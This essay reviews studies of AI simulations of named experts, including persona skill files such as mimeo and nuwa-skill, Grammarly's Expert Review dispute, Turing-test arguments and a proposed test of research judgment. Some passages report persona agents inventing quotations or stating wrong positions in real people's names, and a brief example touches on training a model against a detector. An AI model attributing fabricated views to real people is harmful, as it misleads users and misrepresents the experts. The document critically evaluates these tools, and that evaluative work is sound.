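### Introductions as a record of thinking

The benchmark treats introductions as evidence of how a researcher thinks, but researchers usually write them after they know the results. Relying on first-author papers limits the influence of co-authors. But senior AI researchers are mostly last authors, so many first-author papers by people who are now famous probably date from their student years, when a supervisor may have chosen the problem and the method.

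Motivation, the passage closest to a researcher's reasons, was the hardest to identify. In 199 papers that both the students and the software processed, the word overlap between their extractions was 73 percent for background and 57 percent for motivation. This doesn't affect the main results, which use only the students' work, but it suggests that researchers' reasons aren't always easy to find in introductions.

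The researchers themselves took no part. Dennett could say which machine answers he would endorse, whereas the doctoral students had to infer each researcher's thinking from published papers. The researchers could have said whether they had considered and rejected a proposal, and why. Asking even ten of them would have provided evidence that ratings by others cannot.

### Predicting a scientist's next paper

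*MirrorMind*, the study that used the publication lists of 200 scientists, reports more favourable results. Its system keeps three kinds of memory for each scientist: searchable text from their papers, summaries of how their interests changed, and a network of their main concepts. The developers tested it on their Sci-Twin benchmark, which has 16 questions per scientist. Half are factual questions about whether the scientist has worked on a given concept. The other half, which the developers call "style-based", are about which of ten candidate papers the scientist wrote next.

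On the style-based questions, the system chose the right paper 49.3 percent of the time with one language model and 52.4 percent with another, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The developers conclude that the system partly reproduces "how a scientist thinks and reasons".

The questions don't support that conclusion, because they measure neither style nor reasoning. The candidates were summaries written by a language model, which removed most traces of the scientist's prose and left the topic. Scientists tend to stay with a topic, so someone who has just published three papers on one alloy is likely to publish a fourth. The same language models without a memory system scored 37.4 and 42.1 percent, presumably because each question included some of the scientist's recent papers. The memory system added 10 to 12 points, a real improvement in predicting topics.

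So the two studies don't contradict each other. The questions in *MirrorMind* reward a model for expecting a scientist to stay on the same subject, whereas Gu and colleagues chose cases where the subject changes. Their results show the same advantage for continuity, since every model did much better with papers on the same topic.

In a smaller test, the developers tried to separate a scientist's direction from that of the field. The models read one paper by a scientist and picked the keywords of the scientist's next paper from ten options. The wrong options came from the same journal or conference and from papers the scientist had cited. On 151 questions about 20 researchers, the memory system raised the number of right answers from 74 to 80 with one language model and from 79 to 83 with the other, but gains this small could easily be luck.

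The developers also used their simulations to look for ideas that a scientist would probably miss. The simulated scientist rated how obvious each idea seemed, and the system favoured feasible ideas with low ratings. Fifteen real researchers then compared these ideas with ones from an ordinary language model, without knowing which was which, and chose the system's ideas 60 percent of the time. If each researcher made one choice, nine of the fifteen chose the system's ideas, and random choices would do at least that well about 30 percent of the time. Still, this use only requires a simulation to predict what the person would find familiar, which doesn't take good judgment.

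### Continuing other people's novels

In *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared novelists' style with something closer to choice. They gave seven models the opening chapters of five new novels, by authors including Stephen King and Suzanne Collins, and had the models continue the stories. All the novels came out after the models were released, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data.

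GPT-4 Turbo scored how closely each continuation matched the author's style, on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate structure score, from 0 to 1, compared the plot with what the novelist actually wrote. To calculate it, the researchers broke both texts into events and measured how similar each pair of events was:

event similarity = 0.35 × characters + 0.15 × place + 0.50 × action

They ignored pairs that scored below 0.5, then combined the average similarity of the remaining pairs with the share of events matched and the order of the events.

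The best set of instructions combined measurements of the author's language with a list of the author's habitual metaphors, such as treating time as money. It averaged 3.06 for style but only 0.167 for structure. Five literature and English students compared the best continuations with the originals and also rated structure lower than style, giving these instructions 2.6 out of 5 for structure and 3.4 for style. Adding the author's biography and personality to the instructions produced the lowest human rating, a discouraging result for the use of persona files to describe experts.

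Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models write more fluently without getting closer to how the author thinks. They base this mainly on the Qwen models, where the 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than the 1.8-billion version for style (3.42 compared with 2.18) but lower for structure (0.068 compared with 0.117). The improvement in style is too large to be chance. The drop in structure could be chance, because scores varied so much between continuations that a difference of this size would occur by chance about one time in five. In the Llama family, the larger model did better on both measures. All but one of the models were very small even when the study appeared, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size among today's leading models.

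The structure score is also a harsh test of whether a model thinks like a novelist, because many different events could plausibly follow an opening chapter, and the author might have chosen others on another day. If the next chapter introduces new characters, a model can't guess their names, and its best possible similarity for those events drops to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues didn't have another novelist continue the same chapters, so we don't know what score a skilled human imitator would get.

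## Files that make an AI answer as a named expert

In 2026 developers began sharing text files that make an AI answer as a named expert. Each persona file describes the expert's views, methods and manner, and an AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through a task) reads it before answering. This takes no fine-tuning, so someone can make a file in minutes, and anyone can read, correct or share it. Many of the files use the Agent Skills format, a folder of instructions that the agent opens when they seem relevant to the task.

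In *Distilling Persons into Agents*, Xu compares six such projects. Files about people the user knows, such as a former colleague or an ex-partner, mostly store memories and ways of responding, while those about public figures try to store how the person thinks.

### COLLEAGUE.SKILL and nuwa-skill

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that began as a way to keep a departing colleague's knowledge. It turns chat logs, emails and work documents into two texts. The work text holds the person's standards, procedures and rules of thumb, and the persona text holds their tone and habits of interaction. In one example, an engineer who reviews software checks authentication and the exposure of sensitive data before anything minor. A user can load the work text alone, and the agent should then check things in the engineer's order without copying the engineer's tone.

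Users can also correct a file by telling the agent "he would not say that". The program records the situation, the wrong response and the right one, and keeps the old version in case the correction was a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can introduce the corrector's bias. For example, someone who remembers Hanna Vogt mainly for her smoke alarms could correct a file about her until it mentioned little else.

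For public figures, a quality checker scans the file for mental models, limitations, patterns of expression, internal tensions and links to sources, but it doesn't verify that they are accurate. Zhou and colleagues say they don't claim the files reproduce a person or improve anyone's work. In late May 2026, the project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, and its gallery listed 215 skills by 165 contributors. The project's creator, titanwings, now calls it Distilly and also offers it for mentors, parents and fictional characters.

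Nuwa-skill has a more ambitious aim. Open Skill Index's *nuwa-skill*, a copy of its instructions, states the aim as "Capture HOW they think, not WHAT they said". The user supplies a name, and six agents research the person's writings, long interviews, short posts, critics, decisions and life. From this material nuwa-skill extracts three to seven mental models (ways of looking at problems), five to ten rules of thumb, and a list of things the person refuses to do. The instructions give records of actual decisions as much weight as the person's own writings. This is sensible, though few researchers leave a public record of the projects they turned down.

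A mental model should recur in at least two subjects, have a name that the person coined and help predict the person's stance on new questions. Instead of a coined name, Xu requires that the model not be shared by all intelligent people, which would help keep out the field's usual opinions.

When the file is ready, nuwa-skill runs three tests:

- The agent answers three questions that the person has answered publicly, and its answers should point the same way.
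- The agent answers one question that the person has never discussed, and should sound uncertain.
- The agent writes 100 words of analysis, which should be recognisable as the person's.

The known questions are a weak test of judgment, because the researching agents may already have read the answers. Even without having seen the answers, a model that gave the field's usual view and so matched Vogt on 85 percent of questions would get all three right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). The undiscussed question tests only whether the agent hedges, and the 100 words test whether it matches the expert's voice. agskills.dev's *ilya sutskever perspective*, a file on the AI researcher, went through this process and lists podcasts, talks, posts and about ten hours of sworn testimony among its sources.

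### mimeo and its three claims

None of nuwa-skill's tests compares an agent that has the file with one that doesn't. Kassis (2026) made that comparison for a similar tool, mimeo, in *MIMEO*. He works for K-Dense, which makes mimeo, but most of his results are unfavorable to the tool.

Mimeo takes a name, searches for essays, talks, interviews and other public material, and keeps up to 25 sources. A language model extracts principles, methods and quotations, groups the ones that recur, and writes the file. Mimeo ranks ideas by how many sources contain them, and nuwa-skill similarly counts an argument as a true belief once it recurs three times. Both rules favour what a person often repeats in public over an opinion they stated once.

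Mimeo also checks every quotation against the saved text of its source. In eight runs it removed 41 of 311 quotations, or 13 percent. When Kassis switched the check off for three experts, their files contained two invented sentences among 36 quotations, both attributed to living people. With the check on, none of 34 quotations was invented, but one had the wrong source.

Kassis separates three claims about what a persona file might do. It could supply knowledge that is hard to find, give answers a recognisable persona, or change what the agent decides. He tested these with files on four well-known AI researchers: Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, worked with the mimeo file, with no file, with a one-line instruction to approach tasks as the expert would, or with a profile that a Gemini model had written from memory. The profile was about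 as long as the mimeo file and laid out similarly, so it shows how far a model can get from memory alone. Four models from different companies scored the answers.

### Hard-to-find knowledge

To test knowledge, Kassis wrote 20 questions about statements that appeared in only one of the collected sources. Nineteen questions asked for a characteristic quotation or phrase. He also added a fifth condition, in which the agent got passages from the same sources through BM25. This standard keyword search ranks passages by how often they contain the question's words and gives rare words more weight.

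| What the agent had | Correct answers out of 20, according to Claude Opus 5 | Wrong position attributed to the expert, range over four graders |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 8 | 0 |
| One-line persona | 5 | 1–3 |
| Profile from memory | 9 | 3–4 |
| Keyword search | 17 | 0–1 |
| mimeo file | 20 | 0 |

Mimeo's perfect score means little because Kassis wrote the questions from the same extracted material that went into the files. The keyword search is a more useful comparison. The other three graders marked 15 or 16 of its answers correct, so it provided most of the benefit.

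Nor is the remaining gap clearly real. Depending on the grader, mimeo was right on three to five questions that the search got wrong, and the search was never right where mimeo was wrong. If the two were equally good, each of these n disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that all of them favour the same side is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

That is 25 percent for three disagreements and about 6 percent for five. Six would have ruled out luck by the usual standard.

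The agent without a file usually declined when it didn't know, but the agents with personas written from a model's memory sometimes gave a wrong answer in the expert's name. When asked what Kaiming He considers the most important discovery of deep learning, both agents with personas named residual connections, the technique he is best known for. According to the source, he considers it to be the discovery that what a network learns on one task transfers to others. The difference between zero and three or four errors in 20 could still be luck. Kassis relies on the agreement of all four graders, but they marked the same answers, so their agreement shows that those answers were wrong, not that new questions would produce the same pattern.

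In a smaller follow-up with three less famous researchers, the agent answered 17 of 18 such questions with the mimeo file and six or seven without it. Kassis did not try keyword search in this follow-up.

### Easy to spot until there is work to do

To test whether the persona was recognisable, Kassis gave the agent six short requests, asking, for example, how a first-year PhD student should choose a thesis topic or which three open problems in AI matter most. The judges saw each answer and chose the expert from four shuffled names, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. He then repeated the requests with about 7,000 characters of background attached, including measurements, constraints and competing considerations. The background named no expert and left room for several recommendations.

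| Persona | Short requests | Same requests with background | Engineering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line persona | 67–83% | 42–67% | 25–29% |
| Profile from memory | 71–96% | 54–83% | 25–35% |
| mimeo file | 63–92% | 50–63% | 25–31% |

Each range shows how often the four judges picked the right expert. The background lowered the average by 20 points for the one-line persona, 18 for the profile from memory and 23 for the mimeo file. The judges identified the expert less often on all six requests, which would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. They recognised the expert no more easily with the mimeo file than with the profile from memory, so a recognisable persona is not evidence that anyone consulted the expert's work.

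Kassis's explanation is that the file shapes the answer less when the task supplies more material. If a request for thesis advice comes with no facts, the agent has little to write about except the expert's favourite themes. Once it has measurements and constraints, it has to address them, so two agents with different personas will say many of the same things. The expert's field matters too. Sutton's published views are more useful for planning AI research than for reviewing a programming interface, which may be one reason the judges did barely better than chance on engineering tasks.

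Some of the drop may come from the judges, though. They read the same request as the agent, so the background lengthened what they read from about 400 characters to about 7,300 and could have distracted them. Kassis could have tested this by showing the judges the short request both times.

An answer that is harder to recognise isn't necessarily less faithful. If the real Karpathy reviewed a faulty program, he would also write mostly about its faults. Kassis had no answers from the four researchers themselves, so nobody knows how often the judges would have recognised the real ones. The result is still a reason to be careful with tests that use short, open questions, like those in the Dennett experiment. A persona is easiest to recognise in answers to such questions, but anyone who consults a simulated Vogt about a real project will supply the details.

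### Tests of judgment that every agent passed

Kassis tested decisions in two ways, and in both the agent did so well without a file that neither test could have shown an improvement from adding one.

In the engineering tasks, the agent had to find 21 faults that he had planted. One task was a model-training program of about 120 lines with eight faults. Over three runs, the agent found between 94 and 97 percent of the faults in every condition. The mimeo files therefore did no serious harm, but they could have raised its score by at most five points. Any good engineer should also find these faults, so the tasks measured competence more than fidelity to the person.

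The other test came closer to testing judgment. Kassis wrote 16 new situations, each requiring a decision that followed from one of the expert's principles, and did not name the expert. In one, a 100-layer network fails to train, and the right answer is to change its design in the way He's work suggests, not to keep adjusting its settings. The model scored between 94 and 100 percent in every condition, including the one with no file. The principles had become ordinary good practice, and the model already followed them. Like the 85 questions on which Vogt agrees with her field, these situations couldn't show whether an agent had learned the expert's judgment.

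In normal use, a skill may not influence a decision at all because the agent never opens it. When Kassis installed the files as optional skills and let the agent decide whether to open them, it did so in only 5 of 16 runs and never opened Sutton's.

### Which judge decides what sounds like the expert

The four judges also compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better reflected the expert's documented principles and way of reasoning. In 112 pairs, one answer came from the mimeo file and the other from the one-line persona or the profile from memory. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a tie counted as half a vote. In a separate comparison on the short requests, they chose whether an agent with a file or an agent without one gave better advice.

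| Judge | mimeo's share for sounding like the expert | mimeo's share for better advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Pro | 51% | 17% |
| Grok 4.6 | 41% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 61% |

Claude and Grok significantly preferred the answers based on a model's stereotype of the expert, while the other two judges showed no clear preference. None significantly preferred mimeo. On the quality of advice, Claude and GPT-5.6 favoured the agent without a file. The evidence on quality is weak because there were only six requests.

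Model judges probably favor the stereotyped answers because they have to compare each answer with their existing information about the expert, and the stereotyped answers came from the same sort of information. If a judge's information about He is mostly about residual connections, it may rate an answer about them as more like him than an answer containing his actual opinion. Kassis offers this as a hypothesis, since he had no way to check which answer the experts would have given.

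Choosing the most consistent judges wouldn't help, because the two that favoured stereotypes, Claude and Grok, were also the two whose verdicts on likeness changed least when the answers swapped places. The judges agreed much better on questions with an answer key. Similarly, the model reviewers of invented papers would have been easier to trust if they had had a way to check the results. The benchmark on 217 AI researchers relied on a single model judge for its consistency scores.

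### Useful copies that are not faithful

Some uses of a simulated expert don't require much fidelity. In *Virtual Comments*, Gwern proposes that LessWrong show authors simulated comments on their drafts from the forum's well-known writers. He thinks a generic request for criticism produces flattery and obvious points, whereas asking for a particular writer's reaction makes the model less agreeable. Language models' training data also includes a great deal of LessWrong. If even a model can predict what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, would object to in a draft, the author may as well address the objection before publishing.

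This use is reasonable because the author can judge each objection on its merits. The simulated comments would disappear when the author published, and Gwern would discard any that the model expected readers to rate poorly. But asking for highly rated comments makes the model more likely to invent experience, which he warns about. Readers rate evidence highly, so the model may write that "Gwern" has tried the method a hundred times and it never worked. An author can't check that claim by thinking about it, and Gwern's name would make it persuasive.

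In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong about building a replica of Yudkowsky, one writer objected that a model trained to speak like someone keeps the usual faults of language models, such as inventing things, getting distracted and failing to learn from experience. The writer also doubted that running many copies would be cheap, since one project was paying $3,700 a month to run four agents for two hours a day. The objection about competence is partly outdated, because agents have since done useful alignment research, but it still applies to invented evidence, as the mimeo results show.

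Another writer agreed with most of this but was more optimistic. He had built a replica of himself by giving Gemini 2.5 about eight megabytes of his own text in pieces and having it combine the results into one answer. He used it to criticise ideas, moderate a group chat and help design its own software. He thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model that could sometimes think like a particular person rather than just answer in roughly that person's style. He didn't expect brilliant insights from a simulated Yudkowsky, but thought it could do routine alignment work such as evaluating models.

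His report deserves some weight, since he knows his own mind better than any outside judge does. But he didn't say how often the replica succeeded, and after reading a good answer it's easy to believe you would have said the same. If he had written down his own answers first, he could have measured how often the replica's matched them.

A third participant thought a good model of Yudkowsky could help, and expected it to answer "Misaligned!" when asked about the failure modes of other AIs. If it gave that answer for every system, users would learn nothing about any of them.

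### Grammarly's Expert Review

In 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature that gave paying users AI-generated comments on their writing under the names of real experts, some of whom had died. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that the experts ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to fairly obscure academics, and that none of them appear to have given permission.

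On 11 March 2026 Superhuman, the company that owns Grammarly, announced it was disabling the feature. The journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action the same day, alleging that the company had used her identity and hundreds of other people's for profit. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised and said the feature had been used very little, but called the legal claims baseless.

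Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* reproduces some of the advice, including a comment under Angwin's name that read "Lead with personal stakes to boost immediacy." The feature also suggested a sentence asking whether Meta could be "quietly leveraging this intimate information", which Angwin found clunky and oddly vague. The company described the comments as "inspired by" the experts' published work and denied any affiliation or endorsement in a disclaimer. A Language Log reader argued that "inspired by" conventionally signals that someone has not authorised a work. People in publishing may understand this, but a student who sees a professor's name beside a comment could easily miss it.

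John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used the names to make AI feedback "feel more credible and domain-specific". Kaag has let a chatbot about Thoreau's *Walden* use his own name, but he recorded 30 hours of commentary for it under contract. The chatbot draws on his words verbatim, so a user can infer that he holds the opinions it attributes to him.

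A user of Expert Review could infer much less. Mehrotra said that the feature drew on publicly available information from other companies' language models, which makes it sound closer to Kassis's profile from memory than to a file with checked quotations. A user could not conclude from an expert's name that the person had seen the draft, would have made the same comment or agreed with it. Angwin learned that she was one of the experts by reading an article online. The name probably did reflect the subject that the software had identified in the draft. When Kaitlyn Tiffany, a writer at The Atlantic, pasted in her own articles to try to bring up her simulated self, Grammarly kept offering other writers matched to the subject.

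## What a voice-matching test shows, and what would test judgment

Vogt's colleagues recognised her manner in the simulation and then trusted its advice. Whether they were right to trust it depends on how often an imitation without her judgment would sound just as much like her.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that builders have made 100 simulated researchers. Twenty have their researcher's judgment as well as the style, and the other 80 have only the style. A voice-matching test passes 90 percent of those with judgment, or 18, and 80 percent of those with style alone, or 64. So 18 of the 82 that pass have the judgment, or about 22 percent, compared with 20 percent before the test.

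Now suppose that a test of judgment passes 70 percent of the copies that have it and 10 percent of those that don't. Then 14 copies with judgment pass and 8 without, so a copy that passes has the judgment with a probability of 14/22, or about 64 percent. This is Bayes' theorem again, written for probabilities instead of odds:

P(judgment, given a pass) = r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × q)

Here r is the probability, before the test, that a copy has judgment, p is the share of copies with judgment that pass, and q is the share of copies without judgment that pass.

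The judgment test is far more useful than the voice test, even though it wrongly fails 30 percent of the good copies, three times as many as the voice test. The usefulness of a pass depends on the ratio p/q, which is 7 for the judgment test and 1.125 for the voice test. It would take 17 passes on independent voice tests to equal one pass on the judgment test, and the voice tests wouldn't be independent, because a copy that convinces one panel of friends by its style will probably convince the next panel too.

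Passing a voice test can even make it less likely that a copy has the researcher's judgment. In the twins that wrote about pandemic memories, richer data improved the content more than the style. Suppose half of the 20 copies with judgment still write like a chatbot and always fail the voice test. Then only 9 copies with judgment pass, along with 64 that have only the style, so the probability that a copy has judgment falls from 20 percent before the test to 12 percent after it passes.

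### Turing's game and Block's machine

The question of what a successful imitation proves goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. The players type their answers so that tone of voice gives nothing away. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. His test therefore had a comparison group, which most later tests of chatbots lack.

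Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. But his example of a good test was a harder kind of questioning, the oral examination, which he wrote is used to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks a student about a sonnet the student has written, and whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The student answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one.

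The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that good conversation alone cannot settle whether a machine is intelligent. He imagined a team of programmers who list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, with one side's replies written as his Aunt Bertha might give them. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

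Nobody could build this machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different conversations of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present his machine as a knockdown objection to Turing's test. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

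Someone who only wants Vogt's advice has less reason to worry about Block's machine. If a table really held her answer to every possible question, it would be as good a guide to her judgment as she is, even if it worked by simple lookup. The worry is that the table is incomplete. A copy that has stored Vogt's published opinions will agree with her on those, but we can predict how it will answer a question she has never discussed only if we know how it produces its answers.

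### Why long questioning helps

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees with Block that the machine is logically possible. But he thinks a machine without the ability would be so unlikely to pass a long enough series of unrestricted conversations that passing is, for practical purposes, as good as a proof.

His argument is about sampling. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. It might still do well if the interrogator happens to choose the ones it can handle. If the interrogator picks k conversations at random, the probability that the machine copes with more than three quarters of them is less than

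e^(−k/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Such a series rules out lucky guessing, but not a machine that has memorised every reply. To address that possibility, Shieber calculates how long a conversation must be for a complete table of replies to be too big to fit in the universe. Even if the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, a very generous estimate, about 140 words of English would be enough, which is less than a minute of talk.

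That figure applies only to a machine like Block's, which relies on a stored reply for every possible conversation. Language models don't work that way. A three-minute chat with a simulated friend shows that the simulation isn't such a machine, but it gives little evidence of whether the simulation would plan a holiday as the friend would.

Shieber also explains that a test loses its force if the interrogator stays on a subject the machine handles well. The conversation looks impressive but provides no information about the machine's general ability. Someone who only reads the transcript has a similar problem, since they can't know how the interrogator chose the questions. He compares this to a rigged software demonstration.

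The short tests on imitations of people mostly have these weaknesses. The Dennett experts and the friends who ranked one volunteer's answers could not ask questions, and the judges in the Personal Imitation Game had to keep to the planning task. The acquaintances who chatted with a model had more freedom, but only for three minutes. None of these tests came close to the long, hostile questioning that would make it implausible to pass without the ability. James Moor, whom Shieber discusses, treated a pass as good evidence that later evidence can overturn. It seems right to treat a pass on the short tests as open to revision too, but as weak evidence.

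Shieber's argument about sensible replies doesn't simply extend to the replies Vogt would give. An interrogator can recognise a sensible reply on the spot, but nobody knows how Vogt would answer a new question without asking her.

### Expert judges and contested views

Two well-known variations on Turing's test change who judges and what they ask about. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed one in 2003 that replaces everyday conversation with expert work. A leading scientist acts as the judge, posing problems to a computer and to another leading scientist in the same field and asking both for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague. The computer passes if the judge can't tell which one is the human.

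A Feigenbaum judge can notice when an answer is wrong, which the crowd workers who compared ChatGPT with its copies often couldn't do. The judge also chooses the problems, so a machine can't rely on prepared answers. But the test measures competence, and a computer could pass as an astrophysicist without resembling any particular one. An imitation of Vogt could pass while disagreeing with her about every open question in the field.

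The economist Bryan Caplan proposed his ideological Turing test in 2011, in reply to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservatives' views but conservatives can't explain liberals' views. Caplan offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room and answer liberal readers' questions for an hour, after which the readers would vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. With six people in the room, readers guessing at random would pick the impostor about 17 percent of the time.

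Caplan's test uses contested views, so giving an answer that everyone accepts is useless. The impostor has to know which reasons the other side finds convincing, and the judges hold those views themselves, so they will notice a caricature. But the test concerns a group, so a model could pass by repeating the group's usual arguments, and a real liberal with unusual opinions might get voted out. The judges can also rely on vocabulary, as Vogt's colleagues did. A test of one researcher's judgment can borrow Feigenbaum's expert judges and Caplan's disputed questions, but it needs that researcher's own answers.

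### Building a test of judgment

The tester first has Vogt and several colleagues answer a large set of new questions, then keeps those on which Vogt departs from the majority, because the agreement arithmetic showed that shared answers dominate the score. The best questions draw on material the copy's builder couldn't have used. The laboratory evidence that supported van Meegeren's confession came from things he had failed to imitate, and the builder of a simulated researcher has mostly imitated published text. So the tester should use projects Vogt turned down, reviews she wrote privately and proposals that arrived after the copy was finished.

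The set should also contain some questions on which Vogt agrees with the field. If it has only yes-or-no questions on which she dissents, a model that always contradicts the majority gets a perfect score without having learned anything about her.

Vogt then writes down her decision, her main reason and what would change her mind. She hands this over before she sees a copy's answer, so that a persuasive answer can't sway her.

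Next, an editor or a model rewrites every answer, including Vogt's own, in one neutral style and at about the same length. This removes mannerisms such as the smoke alarms and the apologies for small samples. Turing had his players type for the same reason. The tester can check the rewriting by asking people who know Vogt to pick out her answers by their style. If they still can, the rewriting hasn't worked.

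The tester adds control answers to the same questions, some from the plain model with no information about Vogt and others from an imitation of another researcher in the field, built in the same way. The benchmark on 217 researchers used both kinds of control. They are meant to lower q, the share of copies that pass without the judgment, by showing how well a copy could do with just the model's general ability or the habit of sounding like an expert.

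Finally, judges who know the field score each answer's decision and reasons separately, without knowing where the answer came from. They mark whether the decision matches Vogt's, and they compare the reasons with what she wrote down beforehand to see whether the answer gives her main reason.

### An example with forty disagreements

Suppose the tester has 60 yes-or-no questions. Vogt disagrees with most of her colleagues on 40 of them and agrees with most on the other 20. She answers all 60 again three months later. The numbers in the table are invented. For the 40 disagreements, the last two columns count the answers that gave both Vogt's decision and her main reason, as judged from the original wording and after the answers were rewritten in a neutral style.

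| Who answered | Same decision, 40 disagreements | Same decision, 20 shared questions | Same decision and reason, original wording | Same decision and reason, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Vogt | 28 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Imitation of another researcher | 24 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Plain model | 10 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Vogt, three months later | 34 | 19 | 32 | 30 |

On its own, the simulation's score of 28 out of 40 looks excellent. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score zero, and guessing by coin toss would score at least 28 less than 1 percent of the time.

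The result looks even better next to the plain model, which agrees with Vogt on only 10 of the 40 questions. So not every good model would side with her on them, and whatever the builder added raised the number of agreements by 18.

But the imitation of another researcher scores 24 without any of Vogt's writing, so most of the 18 questions are due to something the two imitations share, such as a general readiness to criticise proposals. On the shared questions, both imitations agree with Vogt less often than the plain model does, which supports this explanation. That leaves only four questions that might be due to Vogt herself. If the two imitations got different results on 12 of the 40 questions, with eight in favour of the simulated Vogt and four against, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 39 percent of the time.

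When Vogt answered the 40 questions a second time, she matched her first answers on 34, so no copy should be expected to do much better than that. The simulation closes 75 percent of the gap between the plain model's score and 34 (18 of 24 questions), and a builder would be tempted to report that figure. It closes 40 percent of the gap between the other imitation's score and 34 (4 of 10).

The rewriting changes only the scores for reasons. In the original wording, the simulation seems to share Vogt's reason on 22 questions and the other imitation on 10, which is much stronger evidence than the decisions gave. After rewriting, the scores are 12 and 9. The judges had apparently been counting a reason as Vogt's when the answer mentioned smoke alarms.

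We can fairly conclude that the simulated Vogt is a good sceptic, but there is little evidence that it is sceptical in the way Vogt is. To detect a real gap of ten percentage points four times out of five, the tester would need about 230 disagreements. If Vogt dissents on 15 percent of questions, she and her colleagues would have to answer about 1,500 to find that many. Running smaller tests on ten researchers and combining the results would be more practical, but it would assess the method of building copies rather than the copy of Vogt.

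### What can still go wrong

Experts contradict themselves. Vogt reversed six of her 40 dissenting answers in three months, and the tester can't tell from the answers alone whether she changed her mind for a good reason, was in a different mood or had misread the question. Choosing questions on which she disagrees with the field makes this worse, because some of the disagreements will have been slips she won't repeat. The tester can ask her twice before the test and keep only the stable disagreements, but this removes the hard cases in which she is still making up her mind, where people may most want her advice.

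Rewriting answers in a neutral style can remove substance. Vogt objects to training a model against a detector by comparing it to covering a smoke alarm that keeps going off, which makes the house quieter but no safer. An editor who cuts the comparison as decoration may also cut her reason. In the example, her own score for reasons fell from 32 to 30 after rewriting, which gives a rough idea of how much was lost. A model that does the rewriting can also add a sensible reason to a thin answer that never had it. Vogt should therefore check the neutral versions of her own answers, and someone else should compare the copies' rewritten answers with the originals.

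The hardest problem is that Vogt's stated reason may not be why she decided as she did. Writing it down in advance keeps her from adjusting it to fit the copy's answer, but she could still have decided by instinct and come up with the reason afterward. Something similar happened with the federal judges who wrote about precedent while their decisions followed their sympathies. One remedy is to ask the questions in pairs that differ in a single fact, such as whether the model is trained against the detector. A copy that shares her real reasons should change its answer when she does, even if neither can explain why.

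### Checking judgment by running the experiments

All of this treats Vogt's answers as the standard, but a model's research judgment can also be tested against the results of experiments. Kanke (2026) did this in October in *RTASTE*. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. For each experiment, the model named a result that would count as success and estimated the probability of getting it. It also ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Separate agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and got usable results from 412.

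This avoids a weakness of earlier studies of research ideas, in which raters judged proposals that nobody had carried out. Kanke notes that models beat humans on novelty in one of these studies, but their advantage disappeared when researchers carried out ideas from it.

Three model auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way that reviewers thought few researchers would propose. The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well, so the 38 percent doesn't show that the models have taste.

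Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the predicted result occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such results had occurred for the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. The six models' average forecast did slightly better, at 0.179.

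Writing style can sway an experiment's result less easily than it can sway a reader, but the test still relies partly on human-style judgment. Whether a prediction succeeds depends on the threshold the model chooses. Four agents tested almost the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as support for it, but the three agents that had required a difference of five percentage points succeeded and the one that had required eight failed. Models also made every judgment of value and novelty. The auditors caught 8 of 10 faults that Kanke had planted, but the two judges of novelty agreed only slightly better than chance, and there were no human researchers to compare with.

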